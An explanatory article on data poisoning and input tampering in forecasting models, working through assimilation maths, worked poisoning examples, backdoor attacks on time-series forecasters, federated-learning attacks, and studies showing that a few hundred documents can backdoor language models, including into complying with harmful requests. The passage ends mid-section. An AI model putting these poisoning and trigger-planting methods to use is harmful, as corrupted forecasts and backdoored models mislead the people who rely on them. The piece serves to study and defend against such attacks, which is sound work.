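# Data poisoning and tampered inputs in predictive models, with weather forecasting as the main case

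## What is data poisoning, and where can data be corrupted in a forecasting system?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a predictive model learns from, so that the finished model gives wrong answers. A predictive model is a program that uses known information to estimate something not yet known, such as tomorrow's temperature or whether an incoming email is spam. Developers build many of these models by machine learning. They show the program many past cases, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers come close to what really happened. Anyone who can change the past cases can therefore change the parameters and the model's answers.

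A properly trained model can also go wrong. It needs new data each time someone uses it, and if those data are false, its answer will probably be false too.

Weather forecasting is vulnerable to both data poisoning and tampered inputs. Forecasting centres depend on measurements from instruments that mostly belong to others, and since 2025 some centres have run models that learned how the atmosphere behaves from an archive of past weather. So far the danger is mostly theoretical. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) knew of no attack on an AI weather model outside theoretical work when they wrote *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the intergovernmental centre that supplies global forecasts to national weather services across Europe.

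### Poisoning and input tampering

Data poisoning in the strict sense, also called training-data poisoning, means corrupting the data a model learns from. Input tampering means corrupting the data a trained model uses to make a prediction.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) draw the line there, though not everyone does. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks first by the stage at which they happen. An attack during training is "poisoning", and an attack that alters the inputs of a finished model is "evasion". The word "evasion" fits a message that gets past a spam filter better than it fits an altered thermometer reading. Mahendran and colleagues use both terms in the same way.

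Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, starts from the same definition but also uses the term more broadly. Its summary extends "data poisoning" to the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories", and a later passage describes poisoning as occurring both before and during a system's operational life. The term is broadened because some AI systems, especially chatbots, look things up while they work. A false web page can therefore mislead them without ever having been in their training data, but this is input tampering rather than data poisoning.

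Poisoned training data and tampered inputs require different remedies. If someone has poisoned the training data, the model's parameters stay corrupted until the developers clean the archive and retrain the model. If someone has tampered with today's input, the parameters are unaffected, and the remedy is to catch the false reading before it does harm.

Both are attacks on integrity. Data and model outputs have integrity when nobody has altered them without authority. Integrity is separate from secrecy and from availability (whether the service runs at all), so a weather archive that anyone can download may still have perfect integrity.

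### What an attacker might want

The simplest aim of data poisoning is to make a model useless in general. Vassilev and colleagues give an early example from 2008, when researchers designed spam messages full of words that appear in legitimate mail. A filter that learned from those messages began to reject legitimate mail too. NIST calls this an availability attack because a model that nobody can rely on is effectively unavailable.

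For a forecast, "useless" has an exact meaning: no skill over the long-term average for the date. Skill compares the forecast's errors with the errors of that average:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast / mean squared error of the long-term average)

Suppose the long-term average for the date predicts a town's temperature with a mean squared error of 9 (a typical miss of about 3 °C). A model with a mean squared error of 2.25 then has a skill of 0.75. If poisoning raises the model's error to 9, its skill falls to zero and it is no more accurate than a table of averages. Above 9, its skill is negative and the table is more accurate. Clean forecasts also drift towards zero skill as they reach further ahead, so a poisoned model should be compared with a clean one at the same range. Poisoning can do serious damage even when the model still beats the averages. For example, a fall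 in skill from 0.75 to 0.5 means that the mean squared error has doubled.

An attacker may instead want the model to be wrong about one chosen case, such as a storm at a particular port, and right about everything else. NIST calls this targeted poisoning when the attacker does it through the training data. Overall scores will hardly change. If the model above makes 10,000 forecasts and one of them is now wrong by 10 °C, the mean squared error rises from 2.25 to about 2.26, and the skill falls from 0.750 to 0.749.

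An attacker who poisons a weather archive in 2026 can't know what the atmosphere will look like on the day in 2028 that they want to spoil, which makes that day's forecast hard to target. A backdoor avoids this problem. The attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in some of the training examples together with a false outcome, and the model learns to connect the two. It then behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. The first demonstration that Vassilev and colleagues describe, from 2017, used a small patch in the corner of an image. In a weather model, the trigger might be an odd combination of values at a few points on the map. However, the attacker needs access twice, once to poison the archive and once to put the trigger into live data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and live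 data.

Tampering with a model's inputs can make its forecasts worse in general or cause a particular wrong forecast, and it requires no access to training. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) reports a computer experiment in which altering less than 0.1% of the measurements made GenCast, an AI weather model from Google, falsely forecast extreme weather.

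### From instrument to starting point

A forecast begins with observations. ECMWF receives around 800 million a day and makes around 60 million quality-controlled observations available to its forecasting system (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026, *From space to forecast*). Most come from about 90 satellite instruments operated by space agencies in Europe, the United States, China and elsewhere. The rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys.

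Data is most exposed to tampering before it reaches a forecasting centre, because so many separate parties handle it. Someone standing next to a weather station can change what its thermometer measures, and the station's owner can change the reading afterwards. Imgrund and colleagues list several possible causes of corrupted satellite data: sabotage by an insider, interference with transmissions, a breach of the ground control centre, flaws in the satellite itself, and deliberate tampering by the operator, which may be a state.

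At the centre, software converts the incoming messages to common formats, and quality control rejects or gives less weight to readings that look wrong. Centres also thin out satellite data where neighbouring measurements are nearly the same, so the gap between 800 million and 60 million doesn't show how many readings are bad. An outsider can influence this stage only by sending readings that will pass the checks. An insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, could alter the checks or make the system discard good readings that contradict a false one.

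Even sixty million observations cluster in some places and leave gaps in others, and they rarely fall on the grid points where a model needs values. The centre uses data assimilation to estimate the atmosphere across the whole grid. It takes a recent short forecast, called the background, as a first guess and corrects it with the new observations. The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of the atmosphere at that moment, and the next forecast starts from it.

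Imgrund and colleagues describe the correction as a balance between two errors: how far the estimate lies from the observations, and how far it lies from the background. With a single temperature at a single place, the balance is short enough to work by hand. The best estimate is the value that makes this sum as small as possible:

(estimate − background)² / background error variance + (estimate − observation)² / observation error variance

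An error variance is the average squared error that the centre expects from a source, so a less reliable source has a larger variance and pulls less strongly on the estimate. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero and solving gives:

analysis = background + K × (observation − background)

K = background error variance / (background error variance + observation error variance)

K lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of the disagreement that the centre settles in the observation's favour.

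Now suppose the background and the true air temperature are both 10 °C, but someone has made the thermometer report 14 °C. The background error variance is 1 and the observation error variance is 4. Then K = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the analysis is 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.8 °C. The forecast therefore starts with an error of 0.8 °C instead of 4 °C.

That protection depends entirely on the two variances. If they are swapped, so that the background is the poor source and the thermometer the good one, K becomes 0.8 and the same false reading gives an analysis of 13.2 °C, four times as far from the truth. A given falsification therefore does most harm through an instrument with an excellent record, in a region where short-range forecasts are poor. Falsifying more instruments also increases the error. With the original variances, four thermometers at the same spot that all report 14 °C count as one instrument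 with an error variance of 1, which raises K to 0.5 and the analysis to 12 °C. This calculation assumes that the four thermometers' errors are independent, which is false if one person controls them all.

A centre also cannot protect itself just by making K small. If the air really had warmed to 14 °C and the background had missed it, the same K of 0.2 would discard four fifths of the correction the background needed. The formula treats a false reading of 14 °C the same way as a true one. It is based on the assumption that errors are accidental and average out to zero, which a deliberate error violates.

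An attacker could also change the variances. Someone with access to the centre's settings could cut the observation error variance from 4 to 0.25, which would raise K to 0.8 without altering any readings.

Real assimilation solves the same kind of problem for millions of values at once. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, fits the observations over a window of time as well as across space. A correction at one point also spreads to its neighbours and to other variables, so a false temperature reading can shift the winds around it. The next short forecast starts from the analysis, so part of the error can carry over into the next background.

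### From the analysis to the user

The model run turns the analysis into a forecast. A physics-based model, such as ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), computes the future state of the atmosphere from equations of motion and heat. An AI weather model uses patterns learned from past weather. The ensemble version of ECMWF's AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), forecasts up to 15 days ahead in 60 six-hour steps, each starting from the output of the one before.

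AIFS starts from the analysis produced by the IFS's assimilation rather than making its own, so any error in that analysis enters both models. Two accidents at ECMWF illustrate the effect. Soon after the first version of AIFS went into service, its forecasts began to show patches of rain far from any real weather system. Slides from ECMWF (2026) call the episode "Rain Pox" and list among the causes a change in the starting values for soil moisture, introduced by a new version of the IFS. In 2026, a larger IFS upgrade changed the analysis again. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% when ECMWF's developers started the old AIFS from the new analysis in tests. The developers had to train the model further on the new kind of analysis to undo most of the damage.

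The changes in both cases came from routine upgrades, not attacks, and the AI model did worse because its input no longer looked like the data it had learned from. However, both were systematic changes to the analysis, and an attacker with a few instruments could not cause a change that large. So these cases show that AIFS is sensitive to its starting point, but not that a handful of false readings would be enough to make its forecasts worse.

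An attacker can also alter the model file, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. ECMWF publishes AIFS openly so that others can run it, and somebody who downloads a copy from an unofficial source could get altered parameters. An attacker would need access to ECMWF's systems to change the copy that ECMWF itself runs.

Forecasting centres run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period with slight variations, and estimate the uncertainty from how far the members spread apart. The ensemble version of AIFS has 51 members (ECMWF, 2025). They all start from the same analysis, according to ECMWF's technical page on the latest version, so a false value in the analysis reaches all 51. Agreement among the members is some evidence that the forecast is stable, but little evidence that the analysis was sound.

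In the last stage, users such as national weather services, grid operators, airlines and phone app makers receive the forecast as data files. Someone who can alter those files in transit or on a user's computer can change a wind speed directly, without tampering with satellite data or assimilation. This violates the integrity of the output, but it is neither poisoning nor input tampering, and ordinary computer security is the defence.

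ECMWF is also testing a much shorter chain. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that takes the latest 30 hours of observations, in five six-hour windows, and forecasts directly from them, with no analysis in between. The system has no K that anyone can set or inspect, so how far one reading can move the forecast depends on what the network has learned. The developers say quality control of incoming observations is one of the difficulties they still face.

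### How old weather becomes training data

An AI weather model needs decades of examples to train on. The old analyses in a centre's archive are an awkward source because the centre changed its methods every year or so, and the record jumps with each change. To produce a consistent history of the weather, called a reanalysis, the centre runs all the old observations through one fixed version of its assimilation system. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis.

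During training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment in the archive and predicts the state a few hours later. The algorithm compares the prediction with the archived state for that later time and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. In many studies of poisoning, the attacker can change the examples but not the labels, which are the right answers that somebody else attached to them. An attacker who alters a weather archive changes both, because the state that serves as the right answer for one prediction is also an input to the next. GenCast, for instance, predicts each state from the two before it, so altering one state in its archive changes the label in one training example and an input in two others.

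Developers usually train a machine-learning weather model on ERA5 first and then on other data. ECMWF trained version 2 of the AIFS ensemble on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022 for 300,000 steps, then fine-tuned it for another 7,900 steps, mostly on the analyses its forecasting system produced day by day between 2018 and 2024. Fine-tuning accounts for only about one in 40 training steps, but it comes last and is meant to fit the model to the kind of analysis its forecasts will start from.

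This means that a tampered input can later poison training data. A false reading that slips through quality control affects that day's analysis and the forecasts that start from it. The analysis then goes into the archive, and the developers of a new model may train on it a few years later. The error in the training data would be smaller than the error in the reading, because ECMWF trains the AIFS ensemble on analyses and never on the observations themselves. In the thermometer example, the archive would hold 10.8 °C instead of 14 °C. A direct attack on the archive would avoid this dilution. The people who maintain the archive could carry one out, as could anyone who breaks into their systems and whoever keeps the copies that other groups train on.

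### Which AI models the centres run in late 2026

ECMWF made the single-forecast version of its AI model, AIFS, operational on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025) and the ensemble version on 1 July 2025. Both have been at version 2 since 12 May 2026 and run beside the physics-based IFS. With that upgrade, ECMWF also stopped its experimental runs of four outside models, including Google's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. In the United States, NOAA runs a single-forecast AI model called AIGFS, an AI ensemble called AIGEFS, and HGEFS, a hybrid ensemble that combines AI and physics-based forecasts. An upgraded AIGFS, fine-tuned on four years of analyses from NOAA's assimilation system, took over on 27 July 2026 (National Weather Service, *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)*, 2026).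 Germany's weather service, DWD, announced the start of its AI model AICON on 2 March 2026 (*Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes*, 2026). Britain's Met Office still bases its operational forecasts on a physics-based model and describes FastNet, the AI model it is building with the Alan Turing Institute, as in development.

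## How does corrupted training data change what a predictive model learns?

The algorithm that trains a model can't distinguish true cases from false ones, so it reduces the errors on both, and the finished model is a compromise between them. That compromise can be lopsided, as a model with a single parameter shows.

### A forecaster with one parameter

Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's temperature anomaly (the departure from the long-term average for the date) as a fixed multiple of today's:

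forecast for tomorrow = φ × today's anomaly

Its developers have 100 pairs of consecutive days, with x for the first day's anomaly and y for the second's. They measure anomalies in standard deviations, so 1 is an ordinary departure and 5 an extraordinary one. They fit φ by least squares, which means choosing the value that makes the sum of the squared errors, (y − φx)², as small as possible. The answer is:

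φ = Σxy / Σx²

In this archive Σx² = 100 and Σxy = 80, so φ = 0.8.

Now an attacker adds one false pair, (5, −5), which represents an extremely warm day followed by an extremely cold one. This adds 25 to Σx² and subtracts 25 from Σxy, so φ falls to 55/125 = 0.44. With four such pairs, φ falls to −20/200 = −0.1, and the forecaster predicts slightly cool weather after a warm day.

The real weather hasn't changed, so the error on real days is:

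expected squared error = 0.36 + (φ − 0.8)²

The 0.36 is the part of tomorrow's weather that today's anomaly can't predict. Poisoning adds the square of the change it has caused in φ. Always forecasting the long-term average would give an error of 1, so after four false pairs the developers would do better to use that average than the model.

| False pairs added | Share of the archive | φ | Expected squared error | Skill |
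|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 × (5, −5) | 1% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 4 × (5, −5) | 4% | −0.10 | 1.17 | −0.17 |
| 25 × (1, −1) | 20% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 100 × (1, −1) | 50% | −0.10 | 1.17 | −0.17 |

The lower rows show that an attacker who uses smaller, less noticeable values needs more false pairs. A false pair (a, −a) shifts both sums by a², so one pair of size 5 has the same effect on them as 25 pairs of size 1.

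The large pair is easy to spot. If anomalies follow a normal distribution, a departure of 5 or more occurs about once in 1.7 million days. The clean model, whose typical error is 0.6, would miss this pair by 9. It would miss the pair (1, −1) by only 1.8, and chance produces an error that large about once a year, so one such pair would not attract attention. Twenty-five of them in an archive of 125 pairs would be suspicious, because chance would produce fewer than one. The attacker would also need enough access to add that many.

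### Two optimisations, one inside the other

The attacker in this example picked (5, −5) by hand. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, set out the general problem of finding the most harmful data. In slightly simplified notation:

attacker: choose P to maximise W(V, θ\*)

learner: θ\* = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the clean training data, and P is the set of poisoned examples. The learner receives the mixture, D ∪ P, with nothing marking which examples are poisoned. θ is the model's parameters, and L is the loss that training minimizes, usually the mean squared error, often with a penalty on large parameters. θ\* is the fitted, poisoned model. V is a set of clean cases that the attacker keeps for scoring the poisoned model, and W is the score. In the example, D is the 100 pairs, P is the added pair, θ is φ, L is the squared error on all 101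 pairs, and W is the squared error on real days.

An attacker computes W over all of V to cause general damage, or only over the relevant cases to cause a particular mistake. The rest of the formulation stays the same.

The attacker's choice of P must also be limited, or the problem has no sensible answer. A single pair (100, −100) would move φ to −0.98. Experimenters therefore cap the number of poisoned examples and the range of their values.

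The difficulty is that P affects the score only through θ\*, so the attacker has to work out how the learner will respond to each candidate. For one added pair in the example, that response is short enough to write down:

φ\* = (80 + xy) / (100 + x²)

Suppose both values must stay between −5 and 5, and the attacker starts from (2, −2), which gives φ\* = 0.73. Making x slightly larger or y slightly more negative lowers φ\*. The attacker repeats small steps in the harmful direction, a method called gradient ascent, until the pair reaches the corner of the permitted range at (5, −5). Raising φ instead would have little effect, because warm days already tend to follow warm days in the clean data. The best single pair within the same limits raises φ only to 0.87.

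A search that starts from a pair the clean model already fits perfectly, such as (2, 1.6), makes no progress. The pair leaves φ at 0.8, where the error is at its minimum, so no tiny step changes the error measurably. For much the same reason, real attacks start from an example with a wrong answer.

### The founding experiments

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, ran this kind of search against a support vector machine, a classifier that sorts inputs into two categories by drawing a boundary between them. Theirs had to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0. They trained it on 100 images and gave the attacker another 500 for measuring the classifier's loss. The attack began with a copy of a real image under the wrong label, such as a 7 labelled as a 1, then altered its pixels step by step to raise the loss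 on those 500 images.

In one set of experiments, a single image altered by an attacker, among 100 training images, raised a classifier's error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Mislabelling an image without altering it did much less. As the attacker's search modified an image of a 7, the lower stroke straightened until the digit began to resemble a 1. The experiments show how fragile a classifier can be under conditions that favour the attacker, who knew the entire training set. The experimenters call that assumption generally unrealistic. Results also varied a good deal from run to run because the training sets were so small.

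Jagielski and colleagues studied poisoning in regression, where models predict numbers rather than categories, which is the case that matters for forecasting. In regression, the attacker can choose both the input and a false answer from a continuous range, and searching over both usually worked better than searching over the input alone. They attacked four kinds of linear regression on three public datasets, which covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates, and house prices. Each experiment used 1,400 records, a third of them for training, and the poisoned share ranged from 4% to 20%.

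At worst, the poisoned model's mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean one. The loan data were harder to damage because they fitted a straight line poorly to begin with, so false records didn't differ as much from the true ones.

A cruder attack did nearly as well. It drew random records that resembled the training data on average, pushed their values to the edges of the permitted range, and gave each record whichever extreme answer did the most harm. It needed only rough statistics about the data and the ability to query the model. On the house prices it took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the full search. Jagielski and colleagues also let the attacker prepare the poison on a substitute dataset. The damage was about as great as before or greater, with one notable exception on house prices, so keeping the training set secret is weak protection.

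The warfarin result became the most famous. With 20% of the training set poisoned, one of the regression models changed its recommended dose by at least 93% for three quarters of patients and by at least 139% for half of patients. With 8% poisoned, the change for half of patients was still 75%. Hershkovitz lists the study among "Prominent Real-World Data Poisoning Case Studies" and cites it as evidence of what "small, targeted changes" can do, but it was a computer experiment, and no patient received a dose from the model. The attack was also indiscriminate rather than targeted, and poisoning 20% of the training set is not a small change.

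### Planting a backdoor in a forecaster

A developer who tests a model on clean data has a fair chance of noticing damage on that scale. A backdoor is meant to survive such tests. The one-parameter forecaster has no room for one, because any change to φ changes every forecast. But suppose it has a second input, z, which is 1 when a chosen pattern appears in the recent record and 0 otherwise:

forecast for tomorrow = φx + δz

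If the pattern never occurs in the clean archive, z is 0 in all 100 pairs, so they don't constrain δ. A single false example with x = 0, z = 1 and y = −5 then sets δ to −5 and leaves φ at exactly 0.8. The model's forecasts on clean data don't change, but it predicts extreme cold whenever the pattern appears. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026), a paper on defending forecasters, gives nearly the same equation for poisoned training data in general: Y = Y₀ + TΔ, where Y₀ is the true outcome, T is 1 if the trigger is present, and Δ is the deviation the attacker wants.

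A neural network isn't given z, so it has to learn to recognise the trigger from raw numbers, which takes more than one example.

In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) were the first to plant a backdoor in a model that forecasts several variables at once. They targeted neural networks that read the last 12 time steps of a record and predict the next 12. Developers train these networks by cutting the record into overlapping windows, using the earlier part of each window as the input and the later part as the correct answer. An attacker who can write to the record, such as a weather archive, therefore controls both the inputs and the answers.

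The attack, BackTime, first trains an ordinary forecaster and finds the moments where its predictions are worst, because a preliminary test on Californian traffic data showed that these moments are the easiest to corrupt. It selects 3% of the time steps. At each one, in 30% of the variables, it overwrites four steps of the record with a trigger and the next seven with the pattern the attacker wants in the forecast, such as a cone-shaped rise and fall. The trigger must stay within 0.2 standard deviations of the last clean value, and the pattern within 0.4.

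A small neural network generates the trigger, whose shape varies with the readings just before it. The network uses only those earlier readings because in live use the attacker won't know the later ones. To train this generator, the attack alternates between two steps. It trains a stand-in forecaster on the poisoned record, then adjusts the generator so that its triggers bring the stand-in's forecasts closer to the chosen pattern. This is the same two-level problem as before, except that the attacker now minimises the distance to a pattern instead of maximising the error.

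Lin and colleagues tested the poisoned records on three forecasting networks. On one of the traffic datasets, the poisoned models' forecasts differed from the attacker's pattern by an average of 17.5 vehicles when the trigger was present, compared with 35.6 for clean models. The poisoned models' error on clean inputs was 18.2 vehicles, so they followed the false pattern about as closely as they followed real traffic. Poisoning had raised their error on clean inputs by less than one vehicle.

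On a weather dataset the distance fell from 94.4 to 15.5. Random triggers alone brought it down to 23.8, so most of the drop did not require the generator. It is slightly unclear which dataset was used. The paper's reference and its count of 21 variables point to a weather station in Jena, Germany, but its appendix describes data from nearly 1,600 places in the United States. In either case the data were local station records, and forecasting those is a much smaller problem than forecasting the global atmosphere.

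The 3% figure also understates how much data the attack changed. The attack overwrites 11 time steps for each one selected, so if the selected stretches don't overlap, it changes about a third of the values in the affected variables, or about a tenth of all values in the record. Even so, two anomaly detection programs for time series did little better than guessing when Lin and colleagues used them to look for the altered stretches.

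BackTime's false pattern has to start immediately after the trigger, and at the same moment in every variable. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Its trigger generator is also given the step at which the pattern should begin in each variable, and it encodes this timing in the shape of the trigger. In the paper's example, the attacker tampers with traffic data at about 18:00. The model then predicts congestion on the side roads half an hour later, to discourage detours, and on the main highway an hour later. The attacker needs full access to the training data but no knowledge of the victim's model.

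Both attacks work on forecasts of at most 12 steps. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked forecasts as long as 720 steps while changing the error on clean inputs by less than 1% on average. They poisoned 10% of the training samples by default, but the attack still worked at 1%. They spread the trigger over several variables and placed each piece at the delay where that variable has most influence on the target. They poisoned samples that looked nothing like the desired pattern, along with some that did, so that only the trigger could explain the outcome.

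However, their attacker runs the training platform and can change the training procedure, giving the few poisoned samples extra weight in the loss. An attacker who can only write false values into an archive has much less control, so the 720 steps don't show what poisoned data could do alone. *Mind the Intention* (2026) applies a similar backdoor to the forecasts used in electricity distribution, and chooses the false forecast for its effect on the operator's decisions.

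### A share of the data, or a fixed number of examples?

Whether a larger archive protects a model depends on what the attacker is after. For general damage, the share of poisoned data is what counts. If ε is the share of (1, −1) pairs in the archive of the one-parameter forecaster, then:

φ = 0.8 − 1.8ε

added squared error = 3.24ε²

A 20% share of false pairs adds 0.13 to the error, while a 2% share adds only 0.0013. If the developers had started with 1,000 true pairs instead of 100, the same 25 false pairs would have left φ at 0.76 and the error almost unchanged.

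Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that this square law is the normal result for a wide class of smooth models. Training on clean data puts the parameters at a minimum of the error, where a small shift in any direction raises the error only slightly. But when they trained language models (the systems behind chatbots) on partly corrupted text, the damage grew as a fractional power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and training length.

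The proposed explanation, proved only for a simplified regression, is that rare and extreme examples carry much of the information. In one version of that regression, where only a few clean examples inform each parameter, the damage grows as the square root of ε, the poisoned share of the data. Cutting that share by a factor of 100 then cuts the damage by only a factor of 10, whereas it would cut it by a factor of 10,000 if the damage grew as the square of ε. A single false example does harm because there are too few true ones to offset it. If forecasting models behave the same way, rare kinds of weather would be the easiest to corrupt, though nobody has shown that they do.

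With a backdoor, however, clean data without the trigger can't dilute what the model learns about the trigger. In the forecaster with the extra input z, one false example set δ to −5, and it would have done so whether the archive held 100 pairs or 100 million.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found something similar in language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used more text for the larger ones, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

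Poisoning the training data with 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on over 20 times as much clean text did not protect the largest models.

The pattern held in smaller experiments with other backdoors, one that made a model switch from English to German and another that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests. For the chatbot, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The number of poisoned examples required varies, though. *SilentCall* (2026), which describes hidden commands planted in AI agents through fine-tuning, also found that this number mattered rather than the poisoned share of the data, but none of its backdoors took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues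 warn that they tried a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones may need more data. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

It is unclear whether a few hundred examples would be enough for a numerical forecaster. The main reason for doubt is the trigger. A nonsense phrase practically never occurs in ordinary text, but small wiggles in temperature or pressure occur all the time. Suppose the pattern behind z also turns up by chance on m clean days, after which the weather is on average normal. With k poisoned examples, the fit becomes:

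δ = −5k / (k + m)

If the pattern occurs by chance on 1% of days, an archive of 100 days contains one such day, and nine poisoned examples bring δ to −4.5. An archive of 10,000 days contains 100 such days, and the same result takes 900 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the archive again. A pattern that never occurs in nature, perhaps an odd combination across many variables, would avoid this problem, but a careful check would also catch it more easily.

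The forecasting experiments don't settle whether the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the record, because Lin et al. and Xiang et al. both set the amount of poison as a share. A more informative test would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while the clean archive grows, as Souly et al. did with text.

Even if the fixed number carries over to weather models, it would matter less for them than for language models, because weather archives are much smaller. ECMWF trained the AIFS ensemble on the years 1979 to 2022, which contain about 64,000 states of the atmosphere at six-hour intervals, and each further year adds fewer than 1,500. Two hundred and fifty poisoned states would be 0.4% of that archive, a share over 2,000 times larger than the one that was enough for the largest language models. However, a weather model trained for 300,000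 steps goes through 64,000 states at least four times. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive updates a model makes on poisoned examples matters most. If they are right, each false state in a weather archive would count several times.

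## Can a weather model's training data be poisoned?

A weather model's training data can be poisoned in a simulation if the attacker controls some of the data. For a real model, how hard it would be to get that control depends on who supplies the data. If several institutions train a model together, the attacker only has to be one of them or break into one. If a single centre trains the model on ERA5, the attacker has to alter an archive that researchers all over the world have copied and studied.

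### One model trained by nine regions

Institutions can't always share their raw data, often for reasons of privacy or policy, but federated learning lets them train a shared model without doing so. A central server sends the current model to each institution, called a client. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the changed parameters. The server averages the parameters and sends out the result to start the next round. The data never leave the client, so the server can't check them for false temperatures.

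Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*, tested what dishonest clients could do to a federated forecasting model. They used three-hourly temperatures two metres above the ground from 2015 to 2020, taken from CERRA, a reanalysis of Europe on a 5.5 km grid. They divided a square of the map into nine tiles of 64 × 64 grid points and treated each tile as a client. The model was a small U-Net, a neural network that compresses a map and then restores its detail. It used the current temperatures and those from three hours earlier to predict temperatures three hours ahead.

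Both attacks altered the correct answers in the training data and left the inputs unchanged. In the cold attack, a malicious client subtracted 2 °C from every temperature the model was supposed to predict. In the patch attack, it overwrote one corner of the map, about a tenth of the tile, with 45 °C, the highest temperature in the dataset. The tests used one, three or five malicious clients out of nine, starting either in the first round or halfway through the ten rounds of training.

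The table gives results for attacks that started in the first round. The last column is for a defence, the trimmed mean, explained below.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Mean bias with plain averaging (K) | Mean squared error with plain averaging (K²) | Mean squared error with trimmed mean (K²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 9 | −0.04 | 4.12 | 4.39 |
| Cold | 1 of 9 | −1.88 | 7.74 | 4.68 |
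| Cold | 3 of 9 | −2.08 | 8.60 | 4.30 |
| Cold | 5 of 9 | −2.09 | 8.25 | 4.35 |
| Patch | 1 of 9 | +0.39 | 4.27 | 15.81 |
| Patch | 3 of 9 | +0.18 | 4.74 | 33.35 |
| Patch | 5 of 9 | +1.11 | 22.17 | 22.42 |

With plain averaging, a single malicious client using the cold attack nearly doubled the error. The patch attack had little effect until most clients were malicious, when it raised the error more than fivefold. The cold attack was somewhat weaker when it started halfway through training, with errors of 7.60 for three malicious clients and 7.00 for five.

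Almost all the error added by the cold attack came from a constant shift. Adding the square of the bias to the clean model's error gives 4.12 + 1.88² = 7.65 for one client, close to the measured 7.74. Anyone who compared a few days of forecasts with thermometer readings would easily notice that the forecasts were all about 2 K too cold. A constant shift also lowers every year's temperatures equally, so it would leave a warming trend unchanged, although Chichifoi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use the attack to hide one.

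The shifts are oddly large, though. Suppose the attack changes only one number in the model, a constant added to every forecast. In each round, the honest clients pull that constant towards 0, the malicious ones towards −2 K, and the server averages the results. The constant should settle at −2 K times the malicious share of the clients, which is −0.22 K for one malicious client, −0.67 K for three and −1.11 K for five. The measured shifts were much larger and hardly depended on the number of malicious clients. The paper's explanation is that a bias repeated every round eventually dominates the model, but the honest clients also repeat their corrections every round. A neural network's parameters don't average as neatly as a single constant, so the result may be real, but it may also come from a mistake in the experiment.

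The paper contains at least one mistake. For a single client that starts the cold attack halfway through, it reports a mean bias of −1.745 K and a mean absolute error of 1.597 K, but a mean absolute error can't be smaller than the magnitude of the mean bias. The row for a single client that starts the patch attack halfway through has identical error figures, so somebody probably copied them from there.

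Poisoned clients have also had large effects on energy forecasts. *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data raised the errors of jointly trained forecasts by up to 131%.

### Why trimming the extremes may not help

With plain averaging, one client can move a parameter as far as it likes by sending an extreme value. The trimmed mean limits this. For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' values, discards the same number from the top and the bottom, and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed how accurate a model trained this way can be. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may send anything at all.)

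Suppose eight honest clients send these values for one parameter:

0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3

The values from eight honest clients average 1. A ninth, malicious client sends 10, which raises the plain average to 2. If the server discards the lowest value (0.7) and the highest (10), the remaining seven average 1.04.

The attacker could send 1.25 instead. The server would then discard 0.7 and 1.3 and keep the false value, but the trimmed mean would be only 1.04. A false value within the range of the honest ones can't shift the trimmed mean much when the honest ones are close together.

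Now suppose that some of the regions are mountainous and others coastal, so that their values spread ten times as widely:

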